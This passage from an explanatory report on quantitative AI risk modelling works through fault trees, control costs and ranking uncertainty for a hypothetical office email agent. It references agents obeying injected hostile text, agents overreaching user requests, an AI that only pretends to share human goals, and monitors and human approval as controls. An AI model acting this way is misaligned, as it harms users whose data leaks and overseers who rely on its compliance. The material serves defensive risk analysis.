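Two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, had the odd result that existing AI lowered the expected damage. This is partly because the language model predicted that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the researchers also found that it often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline without AI. Narrowing a range that is skewed toward high values lowers its mean even if its median stays the same. On a lognormal curve with a median of 10 successful attacks, cutting the error factor from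 10 to 3 lowers the mean from 27 to 12.5. Some of the apparent benefit of AI may therefore be a by-product of the ranges the language model gave.

SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. The comparison between seven rises and two falls needs similar care, because the baseline and AI estimates came from procedures that treat uncertainty differently.

### A 90% interval three points wide

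SaferAI's ranges are wide. A preprint posted in June 2026 gives a much narrower range for a harder question, the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its estimate is 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The surveys and reports it cites for comparison give estimates from about 5% to 80%.

The model has six threats, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. One threat is an AI that only pretends to share human goals. The preprint gives this threat a starting probability of 0.2 and assumes that the three barriers against it fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, so it contributes 2.7%. The other five threats contribute between 1.5% and 2.5% each, and the preprint adds all six contributions together. Every input has a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight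 line to the highest. A simulation with 1,000 runs then produces the interval.

Because the preprint prints all its inputs, anyone can recalculate the result under other assumptions:

| Treatment of the same inputs | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| Independent draws (the published 90% interval) | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| The six starting probabilities all low, then all high | 8.2% to 17.9% |
| Every input at its 5th, then its 95th percentile | 6.4% to 23.5% |
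| Every input at its lowest, then its highest value | 4.3% to 30% |

The interval is narrow mainly because the simulation draws each route independently. Each route has a standard deviation of about 20% of its mean, but when the simulation adds six routes with unrelated errors, the standard deviation of the total falls to about 9% of the mean. The errors are probably related, however, because the starting probabilities all come from a few reports and surveys about the same technology. A reader who thinks one source overestimates the risk from deceptive AI would probably think it overestimates the risk from power-seeking AI too. The range in the second row of the table, which comes from the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, extends well beyond the published interval on both sides.

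Some barriers also appear in several routes. For example, limits on computing power guard against three of the threats, and the simulation draws a separate failure probability for each one. Drawing one probability per barrier and using it everywhere that barrier appears would widen the interval by about a fifth.

The input ranges are narrow too. The starting probability for deceptive AI can't go below 0.15 or above 0.3, and most barriers can vary by only 0.1 in either direction. According to the preprint's notes, several of the ranges appear in no source and were inferred from general remarks. If all six starting probabilities were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the total would be about 4% or 38%.

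The preprint also assumes that the barriers against each threat fail independently, which affects the level of the estimate more than its width. A sufficiently capable AI might defeat several barriers in the same way. If the barriers in each route were completely linked, so that all of them failed whenever the strongest one did, the probabilities for the six routes would add up to 38%. The preprint acknowledges that its interval doesn't capture linked failures, but still describes the narrow interval as a sign of robustness.

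It also presents its agreement with expert surveys as support. Since it took many of its inputs from those surveys and from the same authors, the agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, treats simplifications and gaps in a model as uncertainties that a decision-maker has to weigh alongside the numerical range. Here, those uncertainties are much larger than the three percentage points the simulation reports.

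## How does the model show what a control is worth?

A control enters the tree as a change to one or more basic events. The analyst calculates the chance of a leak with the original probabilities, then again with the changed ones, and the difference is the control's risk reduction. Multiplying that difference by the loss from a leak turns it into money, which the firm can set against the control's cost:

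Net value = (P without the control − P with it) × loss − cost

The calculations here use the firm's central estimates and leave aside how wrong those might be.

### Four controls for the office agent

The firm is considering four controls. Their effects and costs are inventions, like the rest of the example.

- Human approval: an employee reads every outgoing message before it leaves. F, now the chance that a dangerous message gets past both the filter and the employee, falls from 0.3 to 0.1.
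- Recipient checks: a program compares each address with the customer named in the draft and makes the agent choose again if they don't match. E falls from 0.2 to 0.05.
- Short-lived credentials: the agent's login expires after an hour, so most stolen copies are useless. K, which now counts only thefts of working credentials, falls from 0.05 to 0.01.
- A resistant model: the firm pays more for a language model that obeys hostile text less often. M falls from 0.1 to 0.02.

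With human approval, the 24% chance of a dangerous message is multiplied by 0.1 instead of 0.3, so the chance of a leak by email falls from 7.2% to 2.4%. Adding the stolen-credentials route at the OR gate gives 4.4% in total, down from 9.1%. The table shows the same calculation for all four controls, with an assumed loss of $3 million in a year with a leak:

| Control | Risk reduction (points) | Yearly cost | Cost per point | Net value |
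|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 4.7 | $120,000 | $26,000 | $21,000 |
| Recipient checks | 4.2 | $30,000 | $7,000 | $96,000 |
| Short-lived credentials | 1.5 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Resistant model | 0.9 | $40,000 | $43,000 | −$12,000 |

Human approval prevents the most leaks but ranks third per dollar, behind recipient checks and short-lived credentials. The resistant model ranks last on both measures, and with a loss of this size it costs more than it saves.

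In a net value calculation, a 1% chance of losing $3 million counts the same as a certain loss of $30,000. Paté-Cornell considers expected loss an insufficient guide for risk-averse decision-makers, who give more weight to extreme outcomes. A firm that would close after a $3 million loss might sensibly pay $40,000 for the resistant model, just as people buy insurance that costs more than its average payout.

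A control can also make another input worse. Suppose the recipient checker needs its own login to the customer records, which gives thieves one more login to steal and raises K from 0.05 to 0.06. The risk reduction from recipient checks then falls from 4.2 points to 3.8.

### Controls on the same route

Human approval and recipient checks together cut the chance of a leak by 6.1 percentage points, less than the 8.9 points their separate reductions add up to, because both protect the email route. Once recipient checks have removed most addressing errors, the employee has fewer dangerous messages left to catch, so approval cuts the risk by only another 1.9 points. If a leak costs $3 million, that is worth $57,000 a year, less than half the cost of approval. The firm would therefore gain from buying approval alone but lose money by adding it to recipient checks.

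Controls on different routes don't reduce each other's benefit in this way. Approval and short-lived credentials together cut 6.3 points, slightly more than the 6.2 points their separate cuts add up to. The combined cut is larger because, in a year when data would have leaked by both routes, blocking only one doesn't prevent a leak.

Because of these interactions, the firm has to compare whole sets of controls:

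| Controls | Yearly cost | Chance of a leak | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 9.1% | $272,000 |
| Recipient checks | $30,000 | 4.9% | $176,000 |
| Recipient checks, credentials | $45,000 | 3.3% | $144,000 |
| Recipient checks, credentials, resistant model | $85,000 | 2.2% | $150,000 |
| Recipient checks, approval | $150,000 | 3.0% | $239,000 |
| All four | $205,000 | 1.0% | $235,000 |

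A firm with $150,000 that bought the controls with the largest separate reductions would choose approval and recipient checks, leaving a 3.0% chance of a leak. The other set of three would cost $85,000 and leave a 2.2% chance. Even ranking controls by reduction per dollar is unreliable beyond the first purchases. Once recipient checks and short-lived credentials are in place, the resistant model costs about $35,000 per percentage point of reduction and approval about $62,000, which reverses their order.

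Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017), in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems*, found the same problem in the airlock system of a nuclear power plant. At various levels of spending, choosing safety measures as a set left considerably less risk than choosing them by the importance of the parts they protected. Four controls make only 16 sets, which a spreadsheet can list, but twenty make more than a million, so Mancuso and colleagues wrote an algorithm to search the sets efficiently. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (2025) takes a similar approach with attack trees. It adds defences to the tree and looks for the best result a defender can get from each budget.

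*What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) identifies another weakness of priority lists. They ignore whether the uncertain benefits of different measures rise and fall together, so they can't show how to spread the budget across measures that are unlikely to fall short at the same time. In the office, the recipient checker might use the same out-of-date contact list as the filter. It would then mostly correct errors the filter would have stopped anyway, and its true value would be well below 4.2 points.

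Overlapping controls can be worth having. To bring the chance of a leak below 2%, the firm would need both approval and recipient checks. In *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs* (2019), an algorithm for choosing network protections also began to select several protections for the same vulnerability as the budget grew.

Limiting risk can conflict with saving money. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) compares six designs for controlling an imaginary agent that issues refunds. Automated checks that pass doubtful cases to a person have the highest net value, about $2.0 million a year, but leave an expected loss of $333,000, above the company's limit of $300,000. Having people approve every refund, and cutting the number of refunds to what they can review, easily meets the limit but loses $21,900 a year overall.

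*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for the total budget, applying a result by the economists Gordon and Loeb to agents. Under broad assumptions, the best level of security spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. For the office, that limit is $100,000 a year, well above the $45,000 spent on the set of controls with the lowest total cost. But the result assumes that each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, so the rule can fail when the firm must buy a control whole. If human approval were the only control available, it would be worth buying even though its $120,000 cost exceeds the limit.

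### Which input matters most?

The firm may want to know where to look for a control before it has a particular one in mind. Importance measures can help because they rank the basic events rather than controls, and two common measures rank the office agent's inputs differently.

Birnbaum importance is the change in the top event's probability per unit change in one input. To calculate it, the analyst sets the input to 1, then to 0, and subtracts the results, keeping everything else fixed. The chance of a leak would be 44.3% if credential theft were certain and 7.2% if it were impossible, so K, the probability of credential theft, has a Birnbaum importance of 0.37. Lowering K by one percentage point therefore lowers the chance of a leak by 0.37 points.

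Risk reduction worth measures how much the chance of a leak would fall if a basic event never happened. Analysts can express it as a difference or as a ratio, and Rausand cautions in *System Reliability Theory* that the literature does not define importance measures consistently. The ratio is the present chance of a leak divided by the chance without the basic event. For F, that is 9.1% divided by 2.0%, or 4.5.

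| Basic event | Birnbaum importance | Chance of a leak if the event never happened | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| K: stolen credentials | 0.37 | 7.2% | 1.3 |
| E: addressing error | 0.28 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| F: filter failure | 0.24 | 2.0% | 4.5 |
| M: obedience to hostile text | 0.12 | 7.9% | 1.1 |

K, the theft of credentials, ranks first on Birnbaum importance because only one safeguard, noticing the theft, can then prevent a leak, and it fails 40% of the time. As Stamatelatos and colleagues point out, Birnbaum importance does not depend on how probable the theft is. K's probability is already only 5%, so even a perfect control on it would remove just 1.9 percentage points of risk. F ranks first on risk reduction worth because its probability is high and it is part of both email routes.

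Reliabilityweb's *Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analysis Based on Method of Cut Sets* recommends Birnbaum importance when similar effort could improve any of the basic events. That would suit the firm if every control lowered its input by one percentage point for the same price. Birnbaum importance also shows where neglect would do the most harm, because a one-point increase in K raises the probability of the top event more than the same increase in any other input in the table.

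Risk reduction worth puts an upper limit on a control's value. A perfectly resistant model would cut the chance of a leak by 1.2 points, worth $35,000 a year if a leak costs $3 million. The firm can therefore reject a $40,000 model as a single purchase without estimating how resistant it is. The limit depends on the other controls, though. With recipient checks and short-lived credentials in place, it rises to 1.4 points, or about $43,000, because there are fewer years in which another failure would have caused a leak anyway.

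In this tree, the value of a real control is exactly the Birnbaum importance of the input it affects times the amount by which it lowers that input. For human approval, that is 0.24 × 0.2, or 4.7 points. Once the firm knows what a control does, it can use this product or recalculate the tree, and no longer needs a ranking of inputs. Importance measures remain useful when the effect of a change is hard to calculate. The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* gives the example of sorting a nuclear plant's components into categories before deciding which need special treatment.

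### What reviewers catch

To lower F from 0.3 to 0.1, the employee must stop two of every three dangerous messages that the filter misses. Three experiments from 2026 measured how well people do at similar tasks.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by an agent, half of which were unsafe. Many of the unsafe actions looked harmless on their own. In one, the agent asked to send a report to an approved auditor, but several steps earlier it had filled the report with raw data the user wanted kept inside the firm. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of unsafe actions. Those who also saw the user's instructions and a full log of the agent's steps approved 32.5%. A display that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect reduced this to 24.2%,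 though with 20 people per group, the improvement over the log could be due to chance.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 60% of these overreaching actions.

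Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the least encouraging result. Partway through a coding session, researchers replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it.

If the office employee caught the same share of what the filter misses, human approval would have these values:

| Experiment | Unsafe actions stopped | F with approval | Risk reduction (points) |
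|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 67.5% | 0.10 | 4.8 |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 60% | 0.12 | 4.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45% | 0.17 | 3.2 |
| Anthropic, one dangerous command | 13.6% | 0.26 | 1.0 |

The firm's assumption is close to the best of these results. At the worst, approval would be worth $29,000 a year and cost $120,000.

None of the experiments involved misaddressed email, and each has features that could push the result either way. Anthropic's testers had no real code to protect, and the company was arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the volunteers in the Hossain study knew their job was to judge requests, and every second request was unsafe. The office employee would have far less to find, because at the firm's estimate of E, the agent misaddresses a confidential message about once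 every four and a half years. If the filter runs first and stops 70% of these messages, the employee would see one about every fifteen years.

People pay less attention after approving many requests in a row. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Outside the experiment, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The figure is weak evidence by itself because most prompts are harmless, and even a perfect reviewer in the office would approve more than 99.99% of messages. Anthropic's comparison with plan approvals is stronger evidence, since users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure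 to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

Some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of them among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. If the office employee began approving messages unread, F would return to 0.3 while the firm still paid for approval.

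Prompting people less often may not be enough to restore their attention. Yan let one group set standing rules for types of action, such as spending money or deleting something, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. This group stopped less of the overreach than the group that reviewed every action by hand. Its members mostly set the rules to "ask", then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the other group. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people with rules saw only the types of action they hadn't already allowed or forbidden.

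Review is also less effective when staff can't keep up. In Srivastava's model, the share of bad actions stopped is the share that reviewers recognise multiplied by the share of all actions they have time to examine. Reviewers who recognise 85% of bad actions and can examine 600 actions a day stop 85% of the bad ones when there are 300 actions a day, but 31% when there are 1,644. If the office employee had time to review 4,000 of the agent's 10,000 messages a year, the value of approval would fall from 4.7 points to 1.9.

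The firm can cheaply measure how often its reviewer catches dangerous messages by planting dummy ones among the real messages. If the reviewer caught all of the first eight dummies, the firm could be 95% confident of a catch rate above two in three, at least for messages like the planted ones. Seeing dangerous messages more often might also help the reviewer stay alert.

### The costs of stopping good work

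A control's net value should account for the legitimate work it delays or prevents. In the Hossain study, a typical decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 39 with the full log. At those speeds, reviewing 10,000 messages a year would take about 45 and 107 hours, respectively. The firm's $120,000 allows $12 a message, enough for a reviewer to open the attachments and look up the recipient, which is more care than the volunteers took. Volunteers with the linked display also refused 14% of harmless requests. At that rate, the office would hold back about 1,400 good messages a year.

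Automatic controls avoid the problem of boredom but still raise false alarms. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that traced where each file's contents came from and blocked forbidden transfers. With one small language model as the agent, the monitor cut the share of attacks in which unsafe actions went through from 43% to 5%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 86.7% to 83.3%. When the monitor had access to only part of the agent's activity and blocked all uncertain cases, completion fell to 76.7%. If each failed task in the office cost $20 to redo by hand, the 3.3-point drop would add about $6,700 a year to the cost of such a monitor, and the ten-point drop would add $20,000.

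Stricter defences can make an agent slower, more expensive to run and less useful. One system in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) keeps the attack success rate below 1%, but it takes about 14 seconds and 14,600 tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) per task, and the agent completes only 68% of legitimate tasks. The survey warns against ranking defences by such figures because the defences were tested on different problems. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) studied rules that restrict where data may travel among cooperating agents. Better system design could recover only some of the usefulness lost to these rules.

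Sandboxes, which confine an agent to a closed-off part of the computer, can reduce interruptions to the user. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut its permission prompts by 84%. This works only if someone has set the boundary correctly, and an office agent that sends email needs a way out of the sandbox.

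A published success rate for a control also depends on the agent it protected. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, OpenAI's automatic reviewer cut successful prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%. Anthropic's reviewer cut them from 0.09% to zero on Anthropic's own recent models, where almost none were left to prevent. Buying the resistant model would likewise reduce the value of the office firm's other defences against hostile text. The firm therefore needs to estimate its own M before it can use a percentage measured on someone else's agent.

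## When does the ranking of controls survive errors in the estimates?

At the firm's central estimates, human approval cuts the yearly chance of a leak by 4.7 percentage points, recipient checks by 4.2, short-lived credentials by 1.5 and the resistant model by 0.9. All four figures rest on guesses that could be wrong by a factor of three or more. But an error changes the ranking only if it affects one control much more than another, and some errors affect two controls equally.

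### Errors that cancel

Approval and recipient checks both act on the email route. Let q stand for I × M, the chance that hostile text arrives and the agent obeys it, which is 0.05 at the firm's estimates. The chance of a dangerous message is then q + E(1 − q), or 24%. The employee stops two-thirds of the dangerous messages that the filter misses, and the checks prevent three-quarters of addressing errors. The two controls therefore cut the chance of a leak by these amounts:

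- Approval: 2/3 × [q + E(1 − q)] × F × (1 − KD)
- Recipient checks: 3/4 × E(1 − q) × F × (1 − KD)

The last factor excludes years in which data leaks through stolen credentials anyway.

Both formulas contain the factor F × (1 − KD), so F, K and D don't affect which control is better. If the filter failed 90% of the time instead of 30%, both reductions would triple, to 14.1 points for approval and 12.6 for the checks, and approval would keep its 12% lead.

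That leaves q and E. Approval is better if 2/3 × [q + E(1 − q)] is greater than 3/4 × E(1 − q). Subtracting 2/3 × E(1 − q) from both sides leaves 2/3 × q > 1/12 × E(1 − q), and multiplying by 12 gives 8q > E(1 − q). Approval therefore prevents more leaks unless

E > 8q / (1 − q)

With q at 0.05, the limit is 0.42. The firm estimates E at 0.2, so E would have to be about twice as high to reverse the order.

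Approval also catches messages caused by hostile text, but this advantage matters less as q falls. If the firm first bought the resistant model, q would fall to 0.01 and the limit to 0.08. An E of 0.2 is well above that limit, so recipient checks would be better, cutting 4.4 points compared with 4.1 for approval.

Errors in F cancel only if approval removes a fixed share of what the filter misses. If the employee looks for the same warning signs as the filter, a tenth of dangerous messages might get past both, however good the filter is. In that case, if the true value of F were 0.1, approval would add nothing, and an error in F would matter a great deal. Errors in the two-thirds and the three-quarters don't cancel either, because each figure applies to only one control.

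### Break-even values

The value of an uncertain input at which two controls are equally good is called its break-even value. If it lies far outside the input's plausible range, an error in that input alone won't reverse the order. These are the break-even values for approval against two of its rivals, changing one input at a time:

| Input | Estimate | 90% range | Break-even with recipient checks | Break-even with short-lived credentials |
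|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.24 | none |
| M | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.4 | 0.049 | none |
| E | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| F | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | none | 0.10 |
| K | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.2 | none | 0.15 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.7 | none | none |

Short-lived credentials act on a different route from approval, so F no longer cancels. An error in F changes the value of approval but barely affects the value of credentials, while an error in K does the opposite. The order reverses if K × D reaches about 0.06, three times the firm's estimate of 0.02. An error in D alone could not reverse the order, because D would have to exceed 1.

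Several moderate errors can together change the ranking, even when none of them could alone. If F were 0.2 and K were 0.1, both well within their ranges, approval and credentials would each cut the chance of a leak by about 3 percentage points.

The controls' effects also have break-even values. Approval matches recipient checks if the employee stops 59% of what the filter misses, and matches credentials if the employee stops 21%. In the experiments on human reviewers, the share of unsafe actions stopped ranged from 13.6% to 67.5%. Approval therefore ranks above recipient checks only if the employee performs close to the best of those results, and at the worst it would rank below credentials as well.

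When the firm also considers cost, recipient checks rank above approval instead of below it, and this order is much less sensitive to errors in the estimates. Approval costs $90,000 a year more and prevents leaks in an extra 0.5% of years. That is worth the money only if a leak costs more than about $17.5 million, and the firm estimates $3 million. Even if the filter failed every time, the extra protection would be worth only about $51,000 a year.

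### The chance that the better-looking control is better

Break-even values show which errors would reverse an order but not how likely those errors are. With the curves the firm used to simulate a leak, approval beats recipient checks about 74% of the time and beats short-lived credentials about 77% of the time. Approval leads recipient checks by only 12% and short-lived credentials threefold, but the two percentages are close because errors that affect approval and recipient checks alike cancel when the two are compared. Both percentages are somewhat too high because they treat the effects of the controls as known exactly.

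There is a simple formula if the values of two controls follow lognormal curves. Let a and b be the medians, with a the larger. The chance that the first control really is better is

P = Φ( ln(a/b) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) )

Each σ is the logarithm of that control's error factor, divided by 1.645. The correlation ρ is 0 if the errors in the two logarithms are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below x.

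With an error factor of 10, σ is 1.40. For independent errors the square root is then 1.98. If the medians differ threefold, ln 3 is 1.10, and 1.10/1.98 is 0.55, which gives 71%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Ratio of medians | Error factor 10, independent | Error factor 10, correlation 0.8 | Error factor 3, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 78% | 77% |
| 3 | 71% | 89% | 88% |
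| 10 | 88% | 99.5% | 99% |

A threefold lead for one control over another is weak evidence that it is better when each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and the errors are independent. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, the same lead is about as reliable as it would be with independent errors of up to a factor of three.

Shared errors widen a risk model's range for the chance of a leak but make it easier to compare controls. Jackson and colleagues expect such errors to be common, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. An analyst who underestimates attackers' AI will therefore probably undervalue the defences against both.

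A shared error affects the ranking least when it changes both values by a similar factor. If one control's value has an error factor of 10 and the other's has a factor of 2, most of the larger error remains in the comparison even when the two errors always move together. A control whose estimated value is three times the other's is then actually better only 87% of the time.

### Orders that hold for every allowed value

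The formula needs a curve for each control's value, and the analyst may have little basis for choosing one. A stricter test uses only the lowest and highest values of each input. In *A Computational Framework for Prioritization of Events in Fault Tree Analysis*, Toppila and Salo (2013) say that one basic event dominates another if its importance is at least as high for every combination of allowed probabilities, and higher for some. If neither of two events dominates the other, they stay unranked relative to each other, so the result is a partial order.

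*Tools for analyzing epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic risk analysis* (Laitonen, Losoi and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a system that fails if either A or B occurs. The estimates are 5% for A and 1% for B, so A seems more important. But if A could be from 1% to 10% and B from 0.5% to 5%, B might be more probable than A. If better evidence narrowed the ranges to 3–7% for A and 0.5–2.5% for B, A would be more probable wherever the true values fell within them.

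One control can dominate another even when their ranges overlap. For example, the values of two controls on the email route could both vary widely with F, yet one could be better at every value of F. Dominance depends on the difference between their values when both are calculated from the same inputs. If all other inputs are fixed, this difference changes in a straight line as any one input changes, so its lowest value always occurs where each input is at the top or bottom of its range. With six inputs, there are only 2⁶, or 64, such combinations to check.

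None of the office firm's four controls dominates another over the 90% ranges. The closest case is approval over the resistant model. Approval is better in almost every combination, but the resistant model is better by about 3% if E is 0.05, I is 0.8 and M is 0.4. On the firm's curves, the resistant model has less than a 1% chance of preventing more leaks than approval, yet under dominance that chance is enough to leave the two unranked. A cautious analyst may want a test this strict, but it requires more certainty than the firm needs for most purchases.

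### How much of a reactor's ranking survived

Toppila and Salo tested the method on a system that removes leftover heat from a nuclear reactor. Its fault tree has 31 basic events and 147 minimal cut sets. They used 90% intervals for the probabilities and ranked the events by Fussell-Vesely importance, the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing the event. *Prioritizing Failure Events in Fault Tree Analysis Using Interval-valued Probability Estimates* (2012) reports relatively few dominances, so uncertainty had a large effect on the priorities. The method could not order events 5 and 12, even though event 5 was eleven times as important at the central estimates.

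The data in Losoi (2013), in *Optimal Risk Reduction Portfolios in Fault Tree Analysis*, show why. Event 5 causes most of its damage in combination with event 2, and event 12 in combination with event 3. The probabilities of events 2 and 3 each range from about 0.9% to 8.4%. The method allows event 2 to be at the bottom of this range while event 3 is at the top, which is enough for event 12 to overtake event 5.

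But events 2 and 3 have exactly the same estimate and range, so they may be failures of identical components. If they are, their true failure rates should be similar. With one shared rate for both, the comparison between the two main combinations would depend only on events 5 and 12, whose ranges don't overlap, and event 5 would rank above event 12. Laitonen and colleagues noticed this general problem and suggested that errors for identical components should vary together. The method varies them separately, which makes a ranking look less certain than it is.

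Choosing a set of controls gave a more encouraging result than ranking single events. Toppila and Salo (2016), in *Selection of risk reduction portfolios under interval-valued probabilities*, supposed that engineers could eliminate a limited number of the 31 events. They then looked for sets that no other affordable set dominated:

| Events the engineers can eliminate | Possible sets | Undominated sets | Undominated with ranges half as wide |
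|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4,495 | 21 | 5 |
| 5 | 169,911 | 133 | 8 |

The ranges were too wide to identify the best set of five events to eliminate, but they ruled out more than 99.9% of the alternatives. Event 1 was in all 133 remaining sets, so the engineers should eliminate it wherever in their ranges the true probabilities lie. Sixteen of the 31 events were in none of the sets, so the engineers could ignore them. The other 14 were in some of the sets, and the choice among them depended on the uncertain values. Halving the ranges reduced the number of remaining sets from 133 to eight. Narrower ranges cannot add sets to the list, provided they still contain the true values, because a set that is worse than another throughout a wide range is also worse throughout any part of it.

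Losoi used the same reactor data but drew 4,000 random sets of probabilities from the ranges and found the best ten components to duplicate for each set. There are about 44 million ways to choose ten components from 31, and only 97 of them were best for any set. The choice based on the central estimates was best most often, but for only 702 sets (18%), so it is probably not the best choice for the true probabilities.

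The engineer would still be mostly right about which components belong in the best set. Four were in it every time, and thirteen were in it never or almost never. It was uncertain which of the remaining 14 should fill the other six places, but that choice made little difference to the probability of system failure, at least at the central estimates. Duplicating the best six components cut that probability to 9.3% of its original value, and duplicating all 31 cut it only to 7.0%.

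A fault tree's structure can also keep a ranking stable when the failure probabilities are uncertain. In a smaller system that Losoi tested, component 7 does alone what components 5 and 6 do as a pair, so a failure of 7 is as harmful as a failure of both 5 and 6. Every component had a failure probability between 1% and 3%. With a budget to duplicate four of the seven components, the best set included component 7 in all 200 random draws and never included 5 or 6. Even if 7 failed only 1% of the time, 5 and 6 would each have to fail 10% of the time for the pair to fail as often as 7.

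Nuclear engineers sometimes need to sort components into classes instead of ranking them. Borgonovo (2008) found that uncertainty affects this task too, because a component then belongs to a given class only with a certain probability. An analyst can report that probability. For the office firm, it would be more honest to write "approval has about a three in four chance of preventing more leaks than the checks" than to give a numbered list.

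### Two models that agree on the order

The analysis so far assumes that the office fault tree is correct and varies only its numbers, but another analyst might draw a different tree. In a September 2026 paper that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues argue that AI risk needs several models with different assumptions instead of one. Two models may give very different figures for yearly damage yet produce the same ranking of interventions. Jackson and colleagues call such agreement a positive signal and suggest that it may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. Disagreement between models helps identify which assumptions matter most.

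How much agreement between models supports a ranking depends on whether the models could have disagreed. Suppose two teams model the office agent and differ only about the filter. One puts F at 0.3 and gets a 9.1% chance of a leak. The other puts F at 0.9 and gets 23%. Both find approval better than recipient checks, by the same 12%. Their agreement adds little support for the ranking, because F cancels when the controls are compared and the teams would have agreed whatever values they chose for it.

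A third team keeps F at 0.3 but sets M to 0.02. It estimates an 8.1% chance of a leak, close to the first team's estimate, but finds that recipient checks work better. So models can produce similar totals but different rankings, and the reverse can also happen.

All three teams also assume that the reviewer stops two-thirds of dangerous messages. If the true share is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the first two teams agree on the wrong order. Teams that each used a different experiment would have noticed the problem, because approval ranks above the checks under the best of the four results, roughly level with them under the second best, and below them under the other two.

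The value of agreement can be put in numbers. Suppose each of two models has a 71% chance of ordering a pair of controls correctly, and neither order was more likely beforehand. If the models' errors are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is

0.71² / (0.71² + 0.29²) = 86%

If the models share all their errors, they always agree, and the chance stays at 71%. AI risk models probably share some but not all of their errors, because they tend to draw on the same few benchmarks, incident reports and experts. Adding more models of the same kind would help little, just as adding panellists helps little when they all run on the same language model.

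Similarly, Jackson and colleagues say that a single model is at least internally coherent if its inputs keep the same order of importance when different people supply the estimates. They add that this doesn't guarantee the model describes the real world, and they leave open how analysts should combine models that disagree.

The argument is still useful if the models differ in the assumptions that could change the ranking. For approval and recipient checks, this means varying q, E and the share of errors each control stops, and trying trees with different routes. If approval stayed ahead in all of these models, their agreement would be informative. In the office example the order reverses, and the firm learns more from that than it would from ten models that varied only F.

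### What a wrong order costs

Some ranking mistakes make little difference. Suppose the firm concludes from its central estimates that approval prevents more leaks than recipient checks, but E is really 0.5. The checks would then cut the chance of a leak by 10.5 points and approval by 10.3. By choosing approval, the firm would give up only 0.2 points of risk reduction, worth about $5,500 a year if a leak costs $3 million. As long as the controls stop the assumed shares of errors, approval reduces the chance of a leak by at least eight-ninths as much as the checks do, whatever the values of q and E.

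Choosing the resistant model over recipient checks would be a much worse mistake. At the central estimates, the firm would give up 3.2 points of risk reduction, worth about $97,000 a year before counting the cost of the controls. An analyst with limited time should therefore check that no weak control ranks above a strong one before trying to settle the order of two similar ones.

However, two controls with similar estimates may have very different true values. If both have the same average value, an error factor of 10 and independent errors, a firm that always knew which was better would gain 68% more on average than one that picked at random. When the estimates differ threefold, a firm that picks the control with the higher estimate loses an average of 16% of that control's value compared with always picking the better one. When they differ tenfold, it loses about 3%. Picking either of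 two tied controls does little harm only when the errors are small or mostly cancel, as they do for approval and recipient checks.

### When a better estimate is worth buying

If two controls seem tied but could differ greatly, the firm may want to pay for a test or another expert before choosing. Better information is worth buying only if it could change the choice. *Model-based decision processes for agenda building and project funding*, a dissertation on selecting projects, applies this rule to whole sets of projects. It recommends further estimates only where the expected gain in the set's value covers their cost. In the reactor study, Toppila and Salo likewise recommend seeking tighter estimates for controls that appear in some undominated sets but not all. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* lists a similar benefit of risk models for AI, which can show where further evaluations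 would have the most impact.

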